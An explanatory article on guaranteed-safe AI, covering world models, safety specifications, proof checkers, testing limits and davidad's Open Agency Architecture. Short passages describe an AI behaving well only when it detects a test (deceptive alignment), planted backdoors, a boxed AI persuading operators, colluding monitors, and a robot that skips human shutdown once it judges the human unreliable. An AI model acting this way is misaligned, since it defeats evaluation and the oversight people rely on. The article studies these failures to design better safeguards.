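# Guaranteed-safe AI: world models, safety specifications and verifiers

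## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes, and the ideas needed to follow it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for holding advanced AI systems to the kind of safety standard that engineers already meet for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. In all of them, people act on an AI system's output only after a quantitative check has shown that the effects will stay within limits agreed on beforehand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name.

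Suppose an AI system plans the next day's output for every power station on an electricity grid. Before the operators use the plan, a procedure called a verifier uses a world model to check whether the plan meets a safety specification. The world model is a mathematical description of how the grid would respond to the plan, including what the engineers don't know about demand and weather. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require the probability of a blackout during the day to stay below one in 100,000. If the verifier establishes that the plan meets the specification in the world model, the operators carry it out. Otherwise they use a simpler plan that has already passed the check. The AI system itself can be a neural network that no one understands, because the guarantee is about the plan it produces.

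Guaranteed-safe AI takes a lot of work. Somebody has to write the world model and the specification, and the check has to be feasible. Its proponents think this work is necessary because testing, the usual alternative, cannot provide the assurance they want.

### How much a clean test record proves

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes the two kinds of test that developers mostly rely on. In an evaluation, developers put a fixed set of questions to a model, estimate from a sample of answers how often it does something unsafe, and release it if the share is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst outputs they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing unsafe. Either method can show that a system is dangerous, since one bad answer is enough, but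 a clean result is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, a statistician excludes, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so the borderline is p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for specialists in side effects, explains that drug regulation relies on the same rule. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 500.

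A million miles without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, that a car fails at most about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example and conclude that the rate is "probably" below one per million. The hedge is needed because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

Measuring the rate of rare and serious failures takes a great deal of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with some deaths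 allowed, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. A large commercial fleet would accumulate miles much faster, but it would carry the public while the evidence was still being collected.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. A chatbot that gives 10,000 clean answers in testing could still have a harmful-answer rate consistent with three in 10,000. At that rate, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce 30,000 harmful ones daily. Some failures must not happen even once, such as help with a pathogen that then escapes, so no one can run real trials of them. The tester has to simulate them, and a simulation already contains a model of the world, usually one that nobody has audited as a world model.

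All of this assumes that conditions in use match those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, so that the million clean miles were driven under conditions that no longer hold. They add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change. Hostile users change the conditions deliberately by looking for inputs that the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple also points out that when a model is wrapped in software that calls it repeatedly, a practice known as scaffolding, the number of possible arrangements grows so fast that no set of tests covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

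A clean record is also worthless if the system can tell a test from ordinary use. A system that behaves well whenever it detects a test passes every trial, so 3/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the failure rate in use stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a system that subverts its evaluation in this way, by detecting features that only the test environment has. Tests can also miss failures without any scheming by the system. Someone who tampers with its training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, and cryptography can make the backdoor very hard to find for anyone who does not know the trigger. A proof about everything the system might do avoids this problem because it covers the inputs of ordinary use as well as those of the test.

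Testers have better methods than counting trials without failures. If two sensors each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times, and their misses are independent, then both miss it at most once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this sort of calculation with approval. But independence is a claim about the world, and testing each sensor separately does not establish it, since thick fog can defeat a camera and a laser scanner at the same moment. Dalrymple and colleagues would keep evaluations and red-teaming as part of a portfolio, but they claim that the strongest assurances for the most capable systems will also need an explicit model.

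They support it with a comparison from civil engineering. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they write, before a deeper theoretical understanding brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The first figure comes from a footnote in David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge, which the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s* (2020) reproduces. McCullough wrote that some forty bridges a year fell in that decade, "or about one out of every four built". His ratio compares all the bridges that fell in the decade, whatever their age, with the number built in it. The bridge in the period's worst disaster, at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876, was already eleven years old, so it counts as one that fell in the 1870s but not as one built then. The failure rate of new bridges was therefore probably lower than 25%.

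It is also unclear whether theory deserves all the credit for the improvement. *Bridge Disasters in America*, an 1887 tract, also counted at least forty collapses a year in the United States, and blamed nearly all of them on defects that an efficient system of inspection would easily have caught. The comparison still illustrates the aim of guaranteed-safe AI. Engineers today calculate what a new bridge will bear from a model of its structure and use load tests to check the model, rather than driving lorries over the bridge until they feel confident about it.

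### Specifications, policies and proofs

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that applies this attitude to programs and machines. Its practitioners prove that a design has some property in every case the model allows, whereas a tester tries only some of the cases. For example, suppose a water tank holds 100 litres. A controller reads the level once a minute. If the level is below 80 litres, the controller runs the pump for that minute, which adds at most 5 litres; otherwise the pump stays off. The household draws water as it pleases.

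The controller's rule is a policy. A policy maps everything a system has observed so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible next action. Chess programs and chatbots both have policies. A chatbot's observations are the conversation so far, and its action is the reply.

The specification is that the tank never overflows. Overflowing happens in the physical world, so describing it requires a model of the tank and the pump. This is why Dalrymple insists that a specification of physical safety has to come with a mathematical model of the environment. A requirement that the pump stays off whenever the reading is 80 or more would concern only the controller's input and output, and an engineer could check it without knowing what a tank is. Dalrymple notes that specifications about inputs and outputs alone can express some useful properties, but no physical kind of safety.

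The proof takes two lines. If the level is below 80 litres, it is at most 85 a minute later. If it is between 80 and 100, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts at or below 100 litres stays at or below 100, for every possible starting level in that range and every pattern of household use, as long as the model holds. A million simulated minutes without an overflow would have supported only the usual upper bound of three overflows per million minutes.

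The proofs needed for real systems are far too long for anyone to read, so a program called a proof checker has to verify them. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker confirms that every step obeys the rules. The checker can be simple even when the proof was very hard to find. Similarly, it takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one line of arithmetic to confirm that 83 and 97 do. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of an adequate checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code.

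People therefore do not have to trust whoever, or whatever, found the proof. A powerful AI system can search for a proof and provide it as a certificate, a mathematical object that lets others confirm the guarantee without repeating the search. If the system makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the certificate. People do still have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, because even a valid proof does not ensure safety if the model or specification is wrong.

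In formal methods, "safety" has a narrow technical meaning, which Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made precise in the 1980s. A safety property rules out some bad event that would be visible at a definite moment, such as the tank overflowing. The requirement that the tank eventually refills after someone empties it is a liveness property, because no finite wait can show that it has been violated. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, and their safety specifications can include properties of either kind.

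### Bounds, and uncertainty without probabilities

Parts can break, so it is often impossible to prove that nothing will ever go wrong. We can instead prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. Suppose the pump can jam in the "on" position, with a chance of at most one in 10,000 on any one day. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of a jam within 30 days is at most 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. Without a jam, the earlier proof applies and the tank cannot overflow, so the chance of an overflow in those 30 days is also at most 0.3%. Such a bound is sound, meaning that it is never below the true value in the model, whereas an estimate can be too high or too low.

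The figure of one in 10,000 may well come from testing. By the rule of three, 30,000 days of pump operation without a failure would support it at 95% confidence. The guarantee would then still rely on testing and its assumptions, but the tests would cover a single pump, which is far easier to test exhaustively than a whole system in an open world. A regulator can also read the figure and dispute it. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the permitted level of risk by deciding how often per year it will tolerate harms of a given size, which only makes sense if developers have to produce such figures.

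Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to justify a single probability. If the pump comes from a new manufacturer, the engineers may know only that the daily chance of a jam is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, with no basis for calling one value likelier than another. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. One way to express it is a credal set, which contains every probability distribution the engineers can't rule out. A guarantee must then hold for every distribution in the set, including the worst one.

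The choice can decide whether the pump is approved. Suppose the specification allows a 0.2% chance of overflow in 30 days. An engineer who takes the midpoint of the range gets a bound of 0.165% and approves the pump, while one who works with the credal set gets 0.3% and rejects it. The more cautious method may reject a good pump, and a very wide credal set would rule out almost everything.

The household in the example is a more extreme case, because the model gave no probabilities for how people draw water and the proof held whatever they did. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in much the same way, because they don't expect anyone to write an accurate and readable model of a human being. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to check them all.

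### The 2024 paper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in May 2024 with seventeen authors. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse of Oxford University led the drafting. The paper lists six more people as core authors: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber coordinated the project and were among the nine contributing authors. Several of the seventeen already had their own research agendas, and four of them trace the paper to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where they learned how similar those agendas were.

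Dalrymple and colleagues call their work a position paper. It defines the guaranteed-safe AI family, sorts existing approaches by how much assurance each would give if it worked, and sets out a research agenda, but it presents no new system or experiment. They do not claim that the three-part architecture is new. They name the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961, as arguably the first system with separate components for world-modelling, specification and verification.

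## How a world model, a specification and a verifier produce a guarantee

In Definition 3.1 of their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. The specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model, such as a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer given enough computation. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate those effects, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that could not.

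### The formal definition, applied to a small power grid

An appendix to the paper restates the definition in mathematical notation. It begins with a set A of actions the AI system can take, a set S of states the world can be in, and a set O of observations the system can receive. A simple power grid illustrates the rest of the notation. Each hour, the grid is in one of three states (Normal, Strained or Blackout), and a controller decides how many reserve power stations to run.

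The controller follows a policy, which the appendix writes as π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). The asterisk stands for a sequence of any finite length, so the policy's input is the full history of observations and actions plus the latest observation. Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. The grid controller uses a much simpler policy. It observes the state of the grid directly, keeps a few stations in reserve when the grid is Normal, and starts all of them when the grid is Strained.

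The world model is a function m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)). For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The engineers know only ranges for the probabilities, so each set is a credal set. With exact probabilities, each set would contain a single distribution. When the grid is Normal and the controller follows its policy, the chance that the grid is Strained an hour later is between 0.005 and 0.01; otherwise it stays Normal. When the grid is Strained, the chance of Blackout an hour later is between 0.01 and 0.02; otherwise the grid returns to Normal. The model treats Blackout as final because the engineers only want to know whether a blackout happens.

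The specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. For the grid, ψ(π, m) is the highest probability that m allows for a blackout within 24 hours under policy π, starting from Normal. Since the whole model is an input, a specification can also compare policies, for example by limiting how much the AI controller raises the risk above its level under human operators.

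The verifier V : Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]) is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of numbers because the exact value may be too hard to compute. After a minute, a verifier might have established only that the worst-case probability lies between 0.3% and 0.6%. After an hour it might have narrowed this to between 0.45% and 0.46%. (The appendix prints the relation between earlier and later sets the wrong way round, so that the sets would grow with time, but the accompanying text speaks of increasingly accurate estimates.)

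A guaranteed-safe AI system is then the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. Suppose the operators accept a blackout probability of at most 0.5%. They could not use the controller after a minute, because part of the verifier's range is still above that limit, but they could after an hour, when the whole range is within it.

The formal version is weaker than Definition 3.1. It does not require m to resemble the real grid, or anyone to have agreed to a 0.5% risk. A model in which power stations never fail would satisfy the appendix, but it would violate the condition on world models in the main text. People must also choose the risk limit, since the mathematics does not determine it. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, co-author Nora Ammann said she would rather have society make this choice than a single research team.

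### Computing the worst case

Let n(k) be the highest probability of a blackout within the next k hours if the grid is Normal now, and s(k) the same probability if it is Strained now. Write p for the chance that a Normal grid becomes Strained within the hour, and q for the chance that a Strained grid blacks out. With no time left, n(0) and s(0) are both zero. For longer periods, the verifier works backwards from the end:

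n(k) = p × s(k − 1) + (1 − p) × n(k − 1)

s(k) = q + (1 − q) × n(k − 1)

A Strained grid is always at least as likely to black out as a Normal one, so n(k) is highest when p is at its maximum, 0.01. Similarly, s(k) is highest when q is 0.02. With one hour left, s(1) is 0.02 and n(1) is zero, because a Normal grid has to become Strained before it can black out. With two hours left, n(2) = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.0002. With three, n(3) = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.000398. Repeating these steps gives the following figures.

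| Hours left | Worst case from Normal | Worst case from Strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.020% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.040% | 2.020% |
| 4 | 0.060% | 2.039% |
| 24 | 0.455% | 2.426% |
| 48 | 0.927% | 2.889% |

The controller passes for a 24-hour period because 0.455% is below the 0.5% limit. It fails for a 48-hour period, and the longest period for which it passes is 26 hours.

A rougher argument gives nearly the same answer. For a blackout within 24 hours, the grid must become Strained in one of the first 23 hours and black out in the next. Each of these 23 possibilities has a probability of at most 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so their total probability is at most 0.46%. This bound slightly overestimates the risk, but it is sound and anyone can check it by hand.

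The backward calculation is a standard method for robust Markov decision processes, models where the probability that an action leads to a given next state is known only to lie in some set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game against an adversary called nature, who picks the least favourable probabilities the model allows. When an action has many possible results, a computer sorts them from worst to best and gives the worst ones as much probability as their ranges permit. The same method can search for a policy by choosing the action with the best worst case at each step.

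In the grid, the same extreme values are the worst ones in every hour, so the bound also holds if the true probabilities change from hour to hour, as long as they stay within their ranges.

If the ranges are linked, the bound can overstate the worst case. Suppose p only reaches 0.01 in windy weather, but wind also powers the turbines that keep q close to 0.01. The two highest values would then never occur together, so the true worst case would be below 0.455%. The bound would remain sound, but it might lead the operators to reject a good controller. Finding the exact worst case can take far more computation. For discounted rewards, the usual objective in this literature, Suilen and colleagues list evaluating a fixed policy as NP-hard when arbitrary links between states are allowed, so no efficient general method is known. With independent ranges like those of the grid, the evaluation takes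 only polynomial time.

### Constraints on outcomes

Most formal verification of software checks whether a program gives an acceptable output for each input. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items in the right order. Researchers usually verify neural networks this way too. One standard test case is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes ten safety properties for these networks, each of which requires every input from a certain region to produce an output in a safe region. One property requires the network to advise a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

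A similar property for the grid would be that the controller starts every reserve station whenever the grid is Strained. The controller has this property by design. But suppose the reserve stations start more slowly than the engineers assumed, so that q can be as high as 0.03. The controller's outputs do not change, so the property still holds, but the worst-case probability of a blackout within 24 hours rises to 0.68% and the controller no longer meets the specification. Detecting this failure requires a check that includes a model of the grid.

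Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found a real case of this. They modelled how the aircraft move under the networks' advice, assuming conditions favourable to the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and another that flies in a straight line. They then worked backwards from every situation in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, to see whether any could develop from a safe starting distance. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive.

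The search found near-collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks and no rounding. In one, a faster aircraft approaches the one with the avoidance system from behind. The slower aircraft is already moving out of the way, but the system turns it back into the faster one's path.

Such failures would have been hard to find by random testing. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations each for encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes and converge. They found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 of the batches had none.

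They did prove safety for a narrower case, in which the aircraft with the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies only to the version of the system with rounded inputs, and it depends on the same generous assumptions. These assumptions make the proof less valuable. They also make the near-collisions more worrying, since the networks fail even under ideal conditions.

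The boundary between the two kinds of verification is not sharp. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating programs from C into Rust as one application. The specification would require the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. Because the task is purely digital, the world model would describe little more than which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do, whereas a grid or an aircraft needs a model of physical events.

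### Using the controller safely

The verifier's result holds for 24 hours from a Normal start, provided the world model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore describe additional safeguards for while the system is in use, although Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that some authors emphasise them more than others.

The grid operators check the whole policy before they switch the controller on. Another option is to build a fast verifier into the running system to check each action as the AI proposes it. In a self-driving car, a neural network might propose to accelerate and steer left. The verifier would compute the consequences over the next few seconds, and the car would slow down or pull over if the verifier could not confirm that they were acceptable. Dalrymple recommends this option for cases where checking every possible situation in advance would take an exponential amount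 of computation. The drawback is that the verifier has to finish in time, within a fraction of a second for a car.

While the system runs, a runtime monitor compares observations with the world model. An observation that the model rules out shows that the model is wrong. In the example, a Strained hour can only lead to Normal or Blackout, so two Strained hours in a row would refute the model. The monitor can also flag observations that the model allows but makes unlikely. Even with the highest probabilities in the model, three Strained hours would occur on fewer than 0.2% of days, so the operators might set an alarm for the third Strained hour in a day.

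That alarm would often come too late. If the true value of p is 0.05, five times the highest value in the model, the worst-case risk of a blackout is about 2.2% a day, but the alarm would go off on only about one day in ten. Errors in a model take a long time to detect from rare events, which is also why a clean test record proves little. The operators would do better to monitor things that change earlier and more often, such as demand and the condition of the reserve stations. Dalrymple similarly proposes monitoring the sensor readings and estimates on which the safety proof relies.

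When the monitor raises an alarm, switching the AI system off may be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would be unsafe on the road without its controller. An electricity grid also needs constant control, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. The designers therefore have to define a safe state, such as a car parked at the side of the road, and provide a backup controller that can bring the car or grid into that state.

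A backup controller gives up some performance to be safe in a wider range of situations. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. This makes sense because the backup takes over when the main model's assumptions may have failed. On the grid, the backup might cut power to factories that have agreed to this in advance. The engineers would have to verify the backup from the Strained state as well as from Normal. In a Strained grid, the original controller may carry a 2% risk of blackout in the next hour alone, which is four times the limit for a whole day.

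The guarantee expires at its horizon, which here is 24 hours. Unless the controller then passes a new check, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. A shorter horizon makes verification easier because the verifier has fewer possible futures to cover. It also lets the engineers update the model with new data more often. If the grid is Normal after 24 hours, the operators can check the controller again and renew its approval. If the grid is Strained, which has a worst-case probability of about 1%, the controller fails the check and the backup takes over.

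Frequent renewals do not keep the long-run risk low, however. A controller that used its full allowance of 0.5% every day would have an 84% chance of causing at least one blackout within a year. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a daily limit of just under 0.003%. The specification therefore has to take account of how often the operators will renew the approval.

### The difference from boxing

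Older proposals for "boxing" a powerful AI system try to make it safe by restricting the ways it can affect the world. An oracle AI, for example, would only be allowed to answer questions. But as Ammann pointed out to The Cognitive Revolution, an AI system that can talk to people can also persuade them to do things. It could send grid operators a plan that causes a blackout, and the box would not prevent them from carrying it out.

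In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier checks the predicted effects of an output. It would reject a plan that leads to a blackout in the world model, whatever channel the plan came through. A plan that passes the check can still have powerful effects, including direct control of every power station on the grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues also let developers add a box, which they would need in some cases. Suppose the AI system sends a written explanation with its plan, and the world model does not include the operators who will read it. The verifier then cannot assess what the explanation might persuade them to do. The developers could restrict the output to a number for each power station, which amounts to a box. Or they could add the operators to the world model, with a set of possible reactions for the verifier to check.

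## From provably beneficial AI to the Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple and colleagues list seven research agendas, published between 2020 and 2024, as central examples of guaranteed-safe AI. Two of them grew out of work from 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell was asking how a machine could pursue what people want when nobody can write it down completely, and Sanjit Seshia how engineers could extend formal verification to systems that learn.

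### A machine that does not know what people want

Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, and the system pursues it even if they left out something they care about. Russell proposes an alternative, provably beneficial AI, in which the machine aims to satisfy people's preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from people's behavior.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan turned this idea into a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows how the reward depends on what happens. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the human.

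In a small example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 48 cents to Harriet and a staple 52 cents. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.04. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each, she gives up four cents, but the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. Because the two share a reward, Harriet does better by choosing actions that teach the robot about her preferences.

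The same four researchers used a similar game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot believes its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human, who knows the plan's value and blocks it when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

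That result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's judgement. A robot that is sure its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better by acting alone once e exceeds 0.4. Russell's theorems are more ambitious than a theorem about a program's outputs because they are about whether people benefit, but they depend on a correct mathematical account of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

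### Verification for systems that learn

Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry posted *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 and published a revised version in 2022. They start from the standard question of formal verification, which is whether a system S, operating in an environment E, satisfies a property Φ. The 2024 framework has the same structure, with E as the world model and Φ as the safety specification.

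An environment model and a formal specification are both hard to write for AI. The designers of a self-driving car can't list everything it will meet on the road, and nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Seshia and his co-authors recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from other objects. They also recommend working out which assumptions about the environment the proof depends on, so that the car can check them while it drives. In guaranteed-safe AI, the runtime monitor does this checking.

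Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2021) adds data to the verification problem. Whether a trained model M has a property P depends on the data it will receive, so Wing writes the problem as D, M ⊨ P, where D is the source of the data and ⊨ means "satisfies". Nobody knows future data exactly, so Wing proposes verifying the model for a whole class of data distributions. A credal set serves the same purpose in a world model.

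Experts need a great deal of time to write formal statements and proofs. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy proposed training AI systems to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language and then prove the results, using each success as further training material. Machines could then do most of the writing that guaranteed-safe AI requires. However, a proof checker can't detect an unfaithful translation, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with what the original text meant.

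Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and Dalrymple, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, trace it to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had recently proposed that AI systems and hardware should act only with proof of compliance, and Bengio was working on AI that estimates the probability of harm before anyone acts.

### Drexler's open agency model

Dalrymple's own agenda owed much to Eric Drexler of Oxford University. The 2024 paper credits Drexler with the idea of building safe AI from separate parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler contrasts this design with the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans nobody else can read and carries them out itself.

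Suppose a company wants to build a factory. In an open agency, several generative models receive the goal and the budget as a prompt and propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a deadline and a budget, while independent monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan.

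Drexler expects several safety problems to become easier in this arrangement. A planning model that receives its goal as a prompt has no lasting goal to defend when people change their minds. Plans have to be in a form that other components can execute, so people can inspect them and reject any that are poorly explained. Drexler considers a single agent more efficient for tasks that call for fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game, and thinks it can be unproblematic there.

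Drexler's open agency contains no proofs. He claims only that imperfect alignment techniques will work better within it and that failures will do less damage. These benefits depend largely on the planners, critics and monitors being different enough not to make the same mistakes or collude. If they were all copies of one model, a flaw that produced a dangerous plan might also lead the critics to approve it.

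### Davidad's architecture

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, combined this division of labour with formal verification in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, posted on 20 December 2022. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page dates Drexler's post two months later, but Kolly and Segerie confirm in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) that the name and many of the high-level ideas came from Drexler. Dalrymple proofread their explanation.

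The architecture was meant to end the "acute risk period", in which somebody could cause a global catastrophe with unsafe AI, without causing such a catastrophe itself. Davidad saw it as a stop-gap while people worked on a fuller solution. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, from August 2023, davidad suggested that such a system might also perform limited tasks such as supplying clean water.

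1. **Learning a world model.** AI systems called modellers would write formal models of the rivers, pumps, chemistry and diseases involved, and experts would review each piece in the way programmers review code. Some modellers would search for trajectories, meaning histories of events over time, that the model allows but experts find very surprising. These may reveal errors.
2. **Eliciting what people want.** Other AI systems, called elicitors, would help people express their requirements in the world model's language. Some would search for trajectories that meet every requirement so far but that people would hate. For example, a plan might guarantee clean water for everyone in a region by removing most of its inhabitants.
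3. **Planning.** A learning algorithm would train policies inside the world model, which would be its only source of information about the world. A verified simulator would look for the worst outcomes the model allows. AI systems could suggest where to look first, but bad suggestions would only waste time and could not make a bound unsound. The stakeholders would then select a policy and decide whether to deploy it.
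4. **Acting.** The chosen policy would work at a high level and delegate details to narrower policies with short time limits. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones.

The time limits replace the off switch. An agent would receive negative reward for continuing past its limit, so it would have a reason to stop even if it were certain about what people want. People could then change course between periods. As davidad acknowledged, this works only if the specification is good enough to keep most people physically and mentally intact until the current period ends.

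When a reader asked whether the Open Agency Architecture was basically Russell's provably beneficial AI, davidad agreed that they had a lot in common but named two likely differences. Russell mostly works with ordinary probabilities, whereas davidad considered credal sets essential. And davidad would ask people to state their requirements in a dialogue rather than infer them from behaviour, because the architecture needed to capture only a small part of human values.

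### What would have to be true

Davidad expected the plan to work if four hypotheses held. One of these, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that people can feasibly train a purely descriptive and predictive world model, with credal sets for uncertainty, that covers the critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period. The hypothesis also requires that a group of people fully understand the model, in the way people understand existing science.

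The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which concerns the specification, holds that there are features humans can understand that score every finite trajectory in the world model at zero or less. If all the scores are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to be safe from existential catastrophe. The hypothesis also holds that bringing all the scores to zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

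Kolly and Segerie report davidad's example that you can be confident your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. If L is the loudest level in a trajectory, a suitable feature would be min(0, 80 − L). A concert that reaches 95 decibels scores −15, while silence and a concert that peaks at 70 decibels both score zero. Once the score is zero, a planner gains nothing by reducing the volume further. The features apply to whole trajectories because scoring only the final state would allow any amount of harm on the way to a good one.

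The third hypothesis was that verification of such policies would become feasible soon enough, and the fourth was that time limits could stop high-performing agents from locking in the future. Davidad was "pretty confident" of the fourth. The time limit also affects how much the specification has to cover. Davidad suggested a limit of some decades for the top-level policy, but Kolly and Segerie describe him as optimistic about specifying features that keep people safe for a few weeks. They warn that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

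davidad expected that if any of the hypotheses was false, this would become apparent before deployment, making the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For verification, this follows from the design, because if the verifier can't establish a tight enough bound, the policy stays in its box and nobody is harmed.

The argument is weaker for the world model and the specification. If both omit the same danger, the verifier can produce a valid bound for a policy that causes it. The modellers and elicitors who look for surprising or repugnant trajectories might discover the omission, but only if the world model can represent the danger. So davidad's claim relies on people noticing what is missing.

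Critics also doubted that anyone could build a sufficient model. Davidad thought that building it would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie wrote that the model would need to cover only quantum chemistry and higher levels. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* with years of experience in quantum chemistry replied that simulating a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A coarser model could leave such details uncertain, with any plan that depends on them rejected, but this might rule out many useful plans. One reviewer doubted that the approach could verify even a robot factory.

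### Does dividing the work help?

The best-known objection to this kind of design is older than davidad's post. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares responded to an imaginary version of Drexler who wants to split AI into separate services, and warned that this version might misrepresent the real Drexler. Soares expected that either the services would lack the essential part of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain so much general intelligence that the whole alignment problem would remain.

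Davidad quoted this passage in the discussion of the architecture as an objection that Soares might raise. Beside it was a GPT-3.5 imitation of Soares that called the plan "really interesting". One commenter apparently confused the two and answered the genuine passage as if a language model had written it. Neither text was Soares's own assessment of davidad's plan.

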